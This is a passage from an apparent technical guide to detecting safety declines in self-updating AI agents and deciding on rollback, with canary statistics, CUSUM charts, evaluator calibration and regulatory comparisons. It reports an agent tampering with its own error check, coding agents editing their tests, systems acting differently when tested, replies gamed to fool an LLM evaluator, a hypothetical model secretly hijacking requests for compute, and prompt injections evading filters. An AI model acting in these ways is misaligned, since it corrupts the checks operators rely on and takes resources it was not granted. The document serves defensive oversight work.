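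When the gate could not replay sessions, it was much weaker. It checked whether the original failure became less frequent over the next three sessions, but did not check for damage elsewhere. The command-line tasks always used this method, and the gate rejected no rules in those four runs.

These results are good evidence that local fixes often cause harm elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the gate improves an agent. Average task scores were higher with the Harness in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance. Tayebati and colleagues did not compare the gate with a system that accepts every rule, so some of the gain may come from the rules themselves rather than from how the gate selects them. Total spending was 1.72 times that of the unmodified agent, and the work took about 1.7 to 7 times as long. The scores measured task reliability, not safety,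 although an operator could add safety metrics to the same test.

A provisional Harness rule affects behaviour while the program is still testing it, whereas Lonkar's candidate reaches no customers before it passes an audit. Under the Harness, if the support agent wrote itself a generous refund rule, it could pay out refunds before the test finished. To prevent this, the operator could keep the Harness's replay test but activate each new rule only after it passes.

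The experiment also exposed a problem that testing rules individually cannot solve. In one run on the app tasks, the Harness agent began 0.017 points ahead of the unmodified agent and ended 0.016 points behind, while its average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Every permanent rule had passed its individual test. The rules may have conflicted, or their number may have made the important ones harder to use, but the data are not enough to tell these explanations apart. A second check, which replayed all the stored failure sessions under the full set of rules, did not prevent the decline. That check flagged drops of 0.05 in single sessions, but this decline was smaller and spread over many tasks.

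### How accepted declines add up

A fixed reference version limits this kind of drift, but it becomes outdated, for instance when the support agent's company adds products or changes its refund policy. Whenever the reference is replaced, Lonkar's "bridge test" compares the new version with the old one on every protected measure.

The ceiling on the total decline, which is the sum of the tolerances, follows from simple algebra. Let *Q* be a version's average score on one protected measure, *R*₀ the original reference, *R*₁ to *R*₅ its five successors and *A* the current version. The difference between the current version and the original is the sum of the differences along the way, because all the intermediate scores cancel:

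*Q*(*A*) − *Q*(*R*₀) = [*Q*(*A*) − *Q*(*R*₅)] + [*Q*(*R*₅) − *Q*(*R*₄)] + … + [*Q*(*R*₁) − *Q*(*R*₀)]

Suppose the current version may fall up to 0.02 below the current reference, and each new reference may fall up to 0.01 below the one before. The first bracket is at least −0.02, and each of the five others is at least −0.01. The sum is at least −(0.02 + 5 × 0.01) = −0.07, so the current version can score at most 0.07 below the original.

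Whether 0.07 is acceptable depends on the measure. If the support agent originally refused 99% of harmful requests, it could end up refusing 92%. If the measure is the share of requests without a violation, the same allowance would let the violation rate rise from 0.1% to 7.1%, or 7,100 violations a day. Tolerances for that measure should be about a hundred times smaller. With 0.0002 for the current version and 0.0001 for each replacement, the violation rate could reach at most 0.17%.

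Small tolerances require a lot of testing. Lonkar's method caps the chance of ever accepting an unfit update at a fixed budget, such as 5%, however many updates the system proposes. It gives the *j*th test a share of the budget proportional to 1/*j*². These shares have a finite sum, so the budget never runs out, but later tests get very little of it and need more data. The numbering must continue after a rejection or rollback, because otherwise the system could keep resubmitting similar updates until one passed by luck.

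In Lonkar's example with three measures and a margin of 0.1, the first test needs 84,564 scored cases for each measure and the hundredth needs 231,929. Most of these cases check the evaluator. The number of cases grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin of 0.02 would need about 2.1 million cases for each measure at the first test, and the support agent's margin of 0.0002 would need about 21 billion.

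No operator could collect that many. Lonkar calls the formulas conservative and notes that other methods can need less data when results vary little, as they do when violations are rare. A standard calculation for comparing two rates gives about 430,000 requests on each version, if the operator accepts a 5% chance of passing an update exactly at the limit and wants a 90% chance of passing a harmless one. Collecting them from a 1% canary would take more than a year. The operator therefore has to replay large numbers of past requests before activation, accept a looser tolerance, or enforce some rules outside the model, such as through a payment system that blocks refunds above a set amount.

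### Existing rules on restoring earlier versions

Regulators and standards bodies already ask for some of this preparation, mostly for software that people update. For vehicles, the main rule is *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which took effect on 22 January 2021 and covers software updates and how manufacturers manage them. According to a slide presentation by Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, manufacturers must record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect and confirmation that it has passed adequate testing. The presentation also says that the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version if an over-the-air update fails. UL Solutions, a certification company, describes the same duty for failed or interrupted updates. A "failed" update most naturally means one that did not install properly. The support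 agent's update installed correctly and then made the agent worse, so a similar rule for AI agents would need a broader trigger.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). One control is for organisations to retain a number of earlier baseline configurations "to support rollback". FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services, reproduces the control without setting a number, so each organisation chooses its own. The retained material includes hardware, software, firmware, configuration files, configuration records and documentation, according to the explanatory note in STIG Viewer's *Retention of Previous Configurations*.

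This covers much of a recovery package, but the note does not mention memory or model weights. How far back a given number of versions reaches also depends on how often the system changes. Three retained versions would cover three weeks of LinkedIn's weekly prompt updates but only 15 hours of Cursor's five-hour checkpoints. A company on Cursor's schedule would need about 200 versions to reach back 42 days, which is how long Anthropic's routing fault lasted.

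NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI, which federal agencies must now call "super intelligence". The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists single agents and groups of agents among the proposed uses. As of 20 October 2026, the only draft on the page was an outline for predictive AI.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, deals most directly with systems that change automatically. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get certain changes to a device's AI authorised in advance. The December 2024 edition includes changes that software makes without human involvement. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, assesses their benefits and risks, and sets out how it will develop, test and release them. It has to define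 the acceptance criteria in advance, as Lonkar does with tolerated declines. The law firm Ballard Spahr adds in *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025) that the update procedures include monitoring in real use and criteria for rolling back, so a manufacturer would have to decide before release what result would make it withdraw a change.

The FDA's recommendations are not binding, and the agency lacked experience with fully adaptive devices when it wrote them. Healthcare Dive reported that, as of November 2024, the agency had authorised change control plans but no adaptive AI devices.

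US medical device law also contains something close to a fixed reference version. Manufacturers can get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device had a change control plan, the FDA explains that the new device must be compared with the version authorised before any changes under that plan. A series of small declines in the older device therefore cannot lower the standard for the new one.

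## Detecting a decline after activation

By the time an update goes live, the support agent's operator has a complete copy of the old version and has practised restoring it. The operator still has to notice that the update has made the agent worse, preferably within hours.

### The change in risk between two versions

To compare two versions fairly, the operator has to score both in the same way. Gong and colleagues define the change in risk as

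Δ*r* = *r*(new version; *J*, *E*) − *r*(old version; *J*, *E*)

Here *r* is the measured risk of one kind of harm, *J* is a fixed evaluator and *E* is a fixed environment, meaning the same requests and test conditions for both versions. A positive Δ*r* means the new version is riskier. For the support agent, Δ*r* is 0.2% − 0.1%, or 0.1 percentage points.

The evaluator has to stay fixed because a stricter one would report more violations from an agent that had not changed. If the operator must replace the evaluator, the old and new ones can score the same saved replies, and any difference in the scores comes from the evaluator. Gong and colleagues would also measure different harms separately unless the operator has stated how to combine them, because in a single total, a fall in wrong refunds could hide a rise in leaked addresses. They add that a positive Δ*r* does not show how much of the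 increase the update caused.

### Four sources of warning

The fastest warning usually comes from a fixed set of test requests that the operator runs again on every version. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends a permanent set, which makes versions comparable, and a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. It also offers a simple statistic for the difference between two versions:

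*D* = Pr[*g*(old version, *x*) ≠ *g*(new version, *x*)]

For each request *x*, *g* is the type of outcome the version chooses, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a human or authorising an action. *D* is the share of requests for which the two versions choose different types of outcome. A value above zero isn't necessarily bad, but staff can read the requests that were handled differently. *D* counts a disputed refund that the old agent passed to a human and the new one approves, but not a refund that both approve and the new agent pays twice as much for, because the type of outcome is the same. *RADE* therefore also checks whether each answer is correct.

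Fixed tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that learns to modify its own tests instead of bypassing a permission check. The existing permission tests would not detect this. When staff discover a new failure and write a test for it, they should also run the test on saved earlier versions, since the failure may have existed before the update.

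A canary is slower but uses real requests. The operator randomly assigns customers to the new version or to an equally large comparison group that stays on the old one. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes canaries of this kind at Netflix. Both groups experience the same holiday rush and payment outages, so a difference larger than chance most likely comes from the update. A comparison with last month's average would not account for these events. The main weakness of a canary is that it is small and short. It can easily miss rare events, and it could end before the problem appears in an agent that deteriorates only as its memory fills, like the simulated customer-service agent in the misevolution study.

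Live monitoring continues after everyone has the update. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), content monitors are typically classifiers, programs that predict how harmful a user's request or a model's reply is. Because live monitoring can cover all 100,000 daily requests, it can collect evidence 20 times as fast as a canary on 5% of traffic. However, it often has no comparison group. A live system's behaviour can also change for other reasons, such as new kinds of requests, different users and updated source documents (Xie, 2026, *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*). A rise in detected violations is therefore not enough to show that the update caused it.

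Reports from users and staff can reveal problems that nobody is measuring. OpenAI's testers, for example, found GPT-4o slightly off. But reports are also the least predictable source, and Anthropic needed weeks to distinguish complaints about Claude from the usual variation. If one in 50 of the support agent's violations led to a complaint, the update would add only two complaints a day. Staff who reconcile refunds with orders may be more likely to notice the violations. Recording the agent's version with each complaint would at least let the operator compare complaints about the two versions.

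### How many requests a canary needs

The size of a canary depends on two risks. One is a false alarm, in which the test reports a decline although the update is harmless. The other is a missed decline. A common choice is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and to require 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real decline of the stated size. The standard formula for the number of requests in each group is then

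*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the old violation rate and *p*₂ is the rate the operator wants to detect. The value 1.645 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate in a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the calculation is

*n* = 6.18 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 18,500

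A canary on 5% of traffic handles 5,000 requests a day and would need 3.7 days to collect enough requests. If the update had doubled the violation rate, the operator would expect about 37 violations in the canary by then and 18 or 19 in the comparison group, so the update would have caused about 19 additional violations. A canary on 1% of traffic would take 18.5 days. At 80% power, the test would miss a doubling one time in five. Raising the power to 90% would take about 25,600 requests per group, or just over five days with the 5% canary.

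These figures are much smaller than the 430,000 requests needed to confirm that an update stays within a tolerated rise of 0.02 percentage points. A doubling is a rise of 0.1 points, five times as large, and the required sample is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the rise.

The starting rate matters too. The table shows a doubling from three starting rates, with a perfect evaluator in each case:

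| Violation rate | Requests per group | Time at 5,000 a day | Additional violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 18,500 | 3.7 days | 19 |
| 1% to 2% | 1,800 | 9 hours | 18 |
| 10% to 20% | 155 | 45 minutes | 16 |

The number of additional violations before detection hardly changes, because the evidence comes from the violations and not from the clean requests between them. An operator can therefore choose fixed tests that are likely to provoke violations. A thousand ordinary requests would provide little evidence about the support agent, but a few hundred difficult refund disputes, in which the old version breaks a rule 10% of the time, could detect a doubling of that rate before any customer is affected. The operator would still need the canary to measure how often violations occur in ordinary traffic.

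An operator who has already given the update to everyone can still return a small group to the old version for comparison. With 5% of customers on the old version and 95% on the new one, the test would need about 6,800 requests in the smaller group and finish in 1.4 days. But the update would cause about 130 additional violations in that time. With a 5% canary, the test would take longer, but the update would cause only 19 additional violations.

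The formula also assumes that requests are independent. Lonkar points out that cases from the same user session may not be, and that treating them as independent understates the uncertainty. A customer who persuades the agent to break a refund rule once may well do it again in the next message. If each conversation contains five requests, and a violation in one always means violations in all five, the test needs five times as many requests. The operator should therefore assign whole customers to a group, and could count conversations with at least one violation instead of individual requests with violations.

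### Why daily checks raise false alarms

An operator who has to wait 3.7 days will be tempted to check the results every morning and stop as soon as the difference seems significant. However, the 5% false-alarm rate of an ordinary test applies to a single check, and each further check adds another chance that random variation will push the difference over the limit. A harmless update has about a 13% chance of causing an alarm with five daily checks, and about 17% with ten. An operator who never stopped checking would be certain to get a false alarm eventually. Lindon and colleagues saw developers at Netflix use ordinary tests this way, and they warn that the false alarms can erode trust in canaries and send people looking for faults that do not exist.

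A sequential test avoids the problem by using a limit that holds for all looks together. A simple version for the support agent needs only the violations in two equal groups. If both versions are equally safe, each new violation is as likely to come from the canary as from the comparison group. If the update has doubled the violation rate, two-thirds of the violations will come from the canary. The operator starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every violation:

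- After a violation in the canary, the operator multiplies the score by (2/3) ÷ (1/2), which is 4/3.
- After a violation in the comparison group, the operator multiplies it by (1/3) ÷ (1/2), which is 2/3.

The score measures how much better a doubling explains the data than no change does. If there is no change, the score's expected value stays at 1 because the average of 4/3 and 2/3 is 1. By a general result in probability theory, there is then at most a 1 in 20 (5%) chance that the score ever reaches 20. The operator can therefore check the score after every request and stop the canary as soon as the score reaches 20.

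For a doubled rate, this test needs about as many requests on average as the ordinary test, but it needs fewer when the update is worse than expected. If the violation rate rose tenfold to 1%, the score would reach 20 after about 14 violations, or six hours, while the ordinary test would still have more than three days to run. Busy and quiet periods do not distort the result because they affect both groups equally. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops a more general test of this type for errors and other events in canaries.

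At Netflix, Lindon and colleagues used sequential tests that compare whole distributions, which can detect longer waits for a few viewers even when the average wait has not changed. In one test, they detected that videos were starting more slowly within about 65 seconds. In another, they took about 11 seconds to detect that some videos were not starting at all. They estimate that the earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Detection would take much longer for the support agent, because its 5% canary would produce only about ten violations a day even at the doubled rate.

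A sequential test also needs a rule for ending without an alarm, because a test of a harmless update could otherwise continue indefinitely. Lindon and colleagues stop the test when the data show, with the chosen confidence, that any difference is smaller than a tolerance set in advance. This could take too long when violations are very rare, so the operator may have to set a maximum duration and accept an inconclusive result.

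### A running total of violations

Once the update has gone to everyone, the operator needs a method that can run for months and quickly detect a change whenever it happens. Hospitals have a similar problem when they monitor surgeons, whose bad outcomes are rare and occur one at a time. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, argue that adding up outcomes over a period before judging them can delay detection. They recommend a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which updates a running total after every case.

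*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the rule:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ)

The new total *C*ₜ is the previous total plus a weight *W*ₜ for the latest case, and it never falls below zero. For the support agent, a violation has the weight ln(0.002/0.001) = ln 2, or about 0.693. A clean request has the weight ln(0.998/0.999), or about −0.001. Each weight compares how likely the outcome is at the doubled rate with how likely it is at the normal rate. A short run might look like this:

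1. The total starts at 0. The first 600 requests are clean, so it stays at 0.
2. A violation raises the total to 0.693.
3. The next 300 requests are clean and lower it to 0.393.
4. A second violation raises it to 1.086.
5. After 200 more clean requests, the total is 0.886, and a third violation raises it to 1.579.
6. The program continues in this way and raises an alarm if the total reaches a threshold set in advance.

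About 692 clean requests cancel one violation. Violations normally occur once in 1,000 requests on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. If the rate doubles to once in 500, the total tends to climb.

The floor at zero keeps a period of good performance from delaying the detection of a later decline. Without it, a month at the normal violation rate would lower the support agent's total to about −920. If the rate then doubled, the total would take about 24 days just to return to zero.

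The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes both in terms of average run length, the average number of cases before an alarm, which should be high while performance is normal and low after a decline. With a threshold of 5, the support agent's detector would find a doubling after about 11,000 requests, or less than three hours at full traffic, but would raise a false alarm about every six days. With a threshold of 9, it would take about 21,000 requests, or five hours, and raise a false alarm about once in 11 months. The higher threshold seems better here because staff who get a false alarm every week will probably start to ignore alarms, although it allows about ten more violations per real decline.

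A CUSUM compares live results with an assumed normal rate, so a change in the mix of requests can distort its score. If refund disputes cause more violations than delivery questions, a holiday season full of disputes could raise an alarm although the agent has not changed. The hospital charts use risk adjustment, which gives each case its own expected rate *p*. When the chart is set to detect a doubling, a clean case subtracts ln(1 + *p*) from the score and a violation adds ln 2 − ln(1 + *p*). A clean refund dispute with an expected rate of 1% would subtract about 0.01, roughly a hundred times as much as a clean delivery question with an expected rate of 0.01%. The larger subtractions from clean disputes would then offset the extra violations that disputes bring. This works only if the operator has estimated the expected rates well.

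The assumed normal rate should come from the reference version, so that small increases cannot gradually become the new normal. However, Xie mentions that a fixed baseline may not suit agents that keep learning. An operator who changes the baseline for this reason can apply the same test and tolerance used when replacing a reference version.

### What evaluator errors cost

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator never makes a mistake. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relationship between the true rate and the rate an imperfect evaluator reports. Applied to violations, it is

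*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

Here *θ* is the true violation rate, *q*₁ is the share of violations the evaluator catches, *q*₀ is the share of good replies it correctly passes, and *p* is the share of all replies it flags. Suppose the support agent's evaluator catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of good replies. It would flag 1.089% of replies at the old violation rate and 1.178% at the doubled rate, so flags would rise by 8% when violations doubled.

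Putting these two rates into the sample-size formula gives about 175,000 requests per group instead of 18,500. The 5% canary would have to run for 35 days and cause about 175 additional violations. Almost all of the increase in sample size comes from the 1% of good replies that the evaluator wrongly flags. Good replies are so common that, at the old violation rate, only about 8% of flagged replies are real violations.

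The operator can avoid most of the extra requests that false flags make necessary by having people check every flagged reply in both groups, without telling them which version wrote it. If the reviewers remove all the false flags, the canary needs about 20,600 requests per group, which takes just over four days. The reviewers would read only about 470 replies in total.

A formula can also correct the reported rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives it as

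*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

For the old version of the agent, this correction turns the reported 1.089% back into 0.1%. It removes the average error but not the random variation that the false flags add, so a test based on the corrected rate would still need about 175,000 requests per group.

It also depends on knowing *q*₀ and *q*₁ for each version. An update can change the agent's style, which may change the evaluator's error rates. Suppose the true violation rate doubles to 0.2%, but the new version writes more politely and the evaluator wrongly flags only 0.9% of its good replies, down from 1%. An operator who still assumed 1% would calculate a violation rate of about 0.09% and conclude that the agent had improved slightly.

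Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data. Language models judged two other models' answers to exam questions, and Fiedler summarised each judge's quality as *J* = *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The support agent's evaluator has a much higher *J* of 0.89, but it still multiplies the required sample by more than nine because violations are so rare.

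Harmless changes can also mislead an evaluator. While developing their Harness, Tayebati and colleagues found that the model scoring the agent had marked it down for using the Harness's own read-only tools. Of the explanations they sampled, 14% listed use of these tools as a fault, and there were 31 unjustified scores of zero. Clearer instructions reduced the share to 0.17% and the unjustified zeros to one. An operator who had not read the explanations could have mistaken the low scores for a real decline.

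Checking flagged replies does not reveal the violations the evaluator missed. If the update doubled the violation rate and also halved the share of violations the evaluator catches, the number of confirmed violations would not change. Random checks of unflagged replies would rarely help, since only about one in 10,000 contains a missed violation at the old rate. The operator can instead plant known violations among the replies the evaluator scores. With 200 planted violations, the operator could estimate a catch rate of 90% to within about four percentage points. The planted violations should resemble the new version's own mistakes, because old examples might be easier to recognise.

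### Lonkar's test of calibration

Calibration means measuring the evaluator's error against a more trustworthy procedure, such as human reviewers who don't know which version they are scoring, and allowing for that error in the decision. In Lonkar's method, both score the same sample of cases. The operator uses the scores to make a cautious upper estimate of how much the evaluator overstates the update's benefit, then subtracts it from a cautious estimate of the benefit. Lonkar repeats this for every update, since each may change how well the evaluator works.

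Lonkar tested calibration in the simulation where an optimistic evaluator had let harmful updates through in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. A good update raised the main score by 0.25, a harmful one lowered it by 0.10, and an update had to show a gain of at least 0.05 to pass. The evaluator overstated the change by 0.25, so a harmful update appeared to gain 0.15 and could easily pass. With calibration, no harmful update passed in any campaign. The same kind of overstatement can affect a canary.

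The protection also led the calibrated rule to reject some good updates when the samples were smaller. With 5,000 cases in each sample, it accepted only 65.7% of the good updates because the evidence for the rest was not strong enough, while the uncalibrated rule accepted all of them. With 20,000 cases in each sample, the calibrated rule accepted every good update.

These results are synthetic, and the good and harmful updates differed much more than the two versions of the support agent did. The simulation shows how an optimistic evaluator affects the results, but it does not estimate how often real evaluators are this optimistic.

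Calibration also fails if the sample is unrepresentative. In another test, the evaluator again overstated gains by 0.25, but the calibration sample showed an overstatement of only 0.05. After the correction, harmful updates still appeared to gain 0.10, and at least one passed in each of the 3,000 campaigns. The support agent's operator could have the same problem if the reviewers calibrated the evaluator on delivery questions and then relied on it for refund disputes.

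### Keeping the evaluator out of the update's reach

All of these methods assume that the updated system can raise its score only by behaving better. A self-modifying agent searches for changes that raise its score, and changing the evaluator may be easier than improving. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), an experiment with coding agents that rewrite their own code, reports that an agent raised its score by interfering with the check meant to detect its errors.

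The support agent should therefore have no access to the evaluator's instructions, the test requests, the alarm thresholds or the program that assigns customers to groups. The Harness has a similar separation, but Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent will not try to bypass it. An operator who cannot assume this needs to run the evaluator under a separate account that the agent's credentials cannot open.

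Even with separate access, an evaluator can be misled if it relies on what the agent writes. An agent that learned to end its replies with "this refund complies with policy" might get a language model evaluator to pass them. A second language model may not help, since Gong and colleagues warn that different evaluators can miss the same problems. They also note that a system may behave differently when it expects a test, so test requests should look like ordinary ones. For refunds, a better option than another model is a simple program that compares the amount in the payment provider's records with the order and the written limit, without reading the agent's explanation.

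## Deciding whether to roll back

An alarm means the support agent's violation rate has probably risen. The operator then has to choose a response, often before anyone knows whether the update caused the increase.

### The range of responses

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) groups the ways to restrict a model already in use into five types: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. The paper is written for developers of the most capable models and focuses on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but most of the list also suits a support agent. These measures require the developer to control access, so they do not work for models whose weights anyone can download.

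A restriction is quick and keeps most of the update's benefits. The support agent's operator could send most customers back to the old version, lower the refund limit or have staff approve each refund. A restriction works best when the operator knows where the harm occurs. If nearly all the additional violations are wrong refunds, removing the refund tool stops them, and the agent can still answer delivery questions.

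Operators can roll back an update without understanding the fault, as long as they have an earlier version with an acceptable record. They lose the update's improvements, including any unrelated to the fault. *Deployment corrections* treats returning to a previous model mainly as a fallback for customers who would otherwise lose the service.

A fix-forward makes sense when the cause is obvious, such as a mistyped refund limit, or when rolling back would do more damage. But O'Brien and colleagues warn that a repair can take a lot of experimentation and testing, partly to make sure it hasn't caused new problems. An operator who fixes forward will usually need to restrict the system in the meantime.

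If no version is acceptable, the last resort is to stop the service. This is the response most likely to harm customers who depend on the system, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree with those customers beforehand on substitutes, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

Sometimes the earlier version is also unsafe. Suppose the update that loosened refunds also closed a security hole that let customers view other people's orders. A rollback would reopen the hole. The operator could restore the old version with order lookup switched off, or add the security fix to the old version, though nobody would have tested that combination.

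An old version can also become unsafe without changing. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to develop better prompt injections, which are texts written to override a model's instructions. The injections get past the filters on another company's model, and the industry has to consider whether to withdraw other models too. In another scenario, a model secretly hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power. The developer shuts it down and refuses to restore any earlier model until it knows whether earlier models could do the same.

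### The cost of waiting a day

Suppose one more day of data would settle whether violations have doubled. Let *p* be the chance that the decline is real, *H* the harm from a day's wait if it is, and *C* the cost of rolling back a harmless update. Waiting costs *pH* on average, and an immediate rollback costs (1 − *p*)*C*. The rollback is better when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

At full traffic, doubling the violation rate adds 100 violations a day. If the operator assigns each a cost of 50 units, *H* is 5,000. If a needless rollback costs 1,000 units in staff time and lost improvements, the threshold is 1,000/6,000, so the operator should roll back once the chance of a real decline exceeds one in six. The formula omits the cost of a justified rollback because the operator incurs it either way, today or tomorrow.

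In a canary on 5% of traffic, each day of waiting would add only 250 units to *H*, but one day is not long enough to determine whether the update weakened safety. The standard test takes 3.7 days, which brings *H* to 925 and the threshold to 52%. The operator can therefore be much more patient during a canary than after full activation.

A restriction often beats both waiting and rolling back. Suppose staff can approve all refunds by hand for a day at a cost of 400 units, and this prevents 80% of the additional violations. The expected costs in units are then:

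| Chance that the decline is real | Wait at full traffic | Approve refunds by hand | Roll back now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 450 | 950 |
| One in six | 833 | 567 | 833 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 900 | 500 |

With these figures, waiting is cheapest below 10%, approval by hand between 10% and 30%, and a rollback above 30%.

The operator still has to estimate *p*. If one update in 20 has doubled the violation rate in the past, the odds of a real decline are 1 to 19 before any evidence. A chance of one in six means odds of 1 to 5, so the evidence has to favour a doubling by a factor of 19/5, or 3.8. The score in a sequential test is such a factor, so an operator choosing only between waiting and rolling back would act at a score of 3.8, well below the limit of 20 that keeps false alarms to 5%. However, up to 26% of harmless updates would reach 3.8 at some point. If the operator finds that rate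 unacceptable, they have probably underestimated the harm of a needless rollback.

### Where the costing fails

Rare, severe harms can dominate the calculation. Suppose the update may have made it possible to trick the agent into sending out the whole customer file. The operator estimates the harm of such a leak at 5 million units and guesses that, if the fault is real, the chance of a leak is 2% per day. *H* is then 100,000, and the threshold falls to about 1%. If the daily chance is instead 0.2%, the threshold is about 9%. The operator can't tell from monitoring which figure is right, because such a leak has never happened.

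In such cases, it is better to name an event that triggers a response without a cost estimate. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of clear evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer would call an emergency meeting, restrict the model to customers whose safety depends on it, and move everyone else to the previous generation. For the support agent, the event could be one confirmed disclosure of a customer's address.

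The formula also doesn't show that the company bears the cost of a rollback, while customers bear much of the harm from violations. O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to restrict their models because of lost revenue, damaged reputations, legal claims and competitors who might be less careful. An operator under those pressures could easily set *C* too high, which is a reason to agree on the figures before an alarm goes off.

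Finally, a rollback tomorrow may cost more than one today, because the agent may keep changing itself in the meantime.

### Automatic triggers and human decisions

A program can respond within seconds at any hour. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic restrictions where people would be too slow, and cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. They also recommend automatically blocking outputs that can't be taken back, such as pathogen designs, because the damage is done once a user receives them. People should still be able to act when monitoring misses a problem or the decision needs careful thought.

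The support agent's decline is slow compared with the failure at Knight Capital. An hour of discussion would allow about four more violations, so a person can decide whether to roll back. But if the alarm goes off at night and nobody reads it for ten hours, there would be about 42 more. A program could immediately require staff approval for refunds and wake the manager on duty.

False alarms are the main argument against automating a full rollback. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for severe responses. A detector that raises a false alarm every six days might be acceptable for switching on refund approval, but it would hardly be acceptable for replacing the live version.

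The hijacked-requests scenario uses both kinds of trigger. At 1 AM, the model starts giving unrelated answers to about 15% of requests, and the share later rises to about 30%. Users see only a tenth of these answers directly and can mark them as unsatisfactory. Once unsatisfactory responses pass 3%, a program cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the leader of the night security team follows a written plan and orders a full shutdown. The automatic limit may be less sensitive than it looks, because if the 3% is a share of all responses, the program would act only when about 30% of answers were wrong, even if users marked every bad answer they saw.

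Outsiders can set off an automatic trigger on purpose. An attacker might want the old version back because it has a known security hole, and a competitor might want to disrupt the service. With the CUSUM threshold of 9 discussed earlier, 14 violations within about ten minutes would raise the alarm if the running total started at zero. A few people who know how to provoke wrong refunds could cause that many.

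The operator can make it harder for attackers to force a rollback by counting each customer only once. A randomised comparison gives better protection, because attackers don't know which version they will reach. If their trick works equally well on both versions, violations rise in both groups and the comparison shows no decline in safety. Making the automatic response a restriction that is safe under either version also helps, because attackers then can't use it to force the old version back into service.

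People remain responsible for the decision to roll back even when it is automated. Whoever approved the threshold decided in advance what would happen, and the operator should record that person's name. O'Brien and colleagues leave open how a company should divide the authority to stop a model, but they describe arrangements in which many people have it. Any worker on a Toyota production line can halt the line, and Amazon's customer-service staff can pull a product from sale after reports of defects.

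Restarting usually requires more approval than stopping. Companies paused several Covid-19 vaccine trials after a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the vaccine was the cause. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. An operator who requires more approval to restart than to stop should expect some needless stops to last longer than a day, which raises *C*.

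### Company safety policies

O'Brien and colleagues want response plans to be as binding as possible, through automatic enforcement, public commitments or legal penalties. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that such responses depend on preset thresholds and on continuous logging and monitoring.

A company's safety commitments can change, as Anthropic's have. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry,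 which Anthropic does not commit to following unilaterally.

Anthropic (2026) says version 3.1 of the policy clarified that the company remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate. This freedom leaves room for judgement, but outsiders cannot check how it is used as they could check compliance with a stated threshold. Pausing development also does not withdraw a model already in use.

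The same history contains non-binding plans from October 2024 for dealing with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety measures. Anthropic would patch the weakness and, if no patch was ready, temporarily change the model's prompt to reinforce its safety limits. Human reviewers would handle cases that needed judgement. Fixing forward in this way is sensible for jailbreaks because an older version may have the same weakness. It is less suitable when an update caused the decline in safety and the earlier version is sound.

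### Finding the cause among several changes

A rollback helps only if the update caused the decline. A quick check is to run the old version on several hundred of today's difficult refund disputes. If the old version breaks as many rules as the new one, something else probably caused the decline, perhaps a new kind of dispute or a change to the payment tool.

The operator should then list everything that has changed since the last good measurement, including changes made by suppliers. Timing alone can be misleading. For example, three overlapping changes to Claude Code looked like one broad decline.

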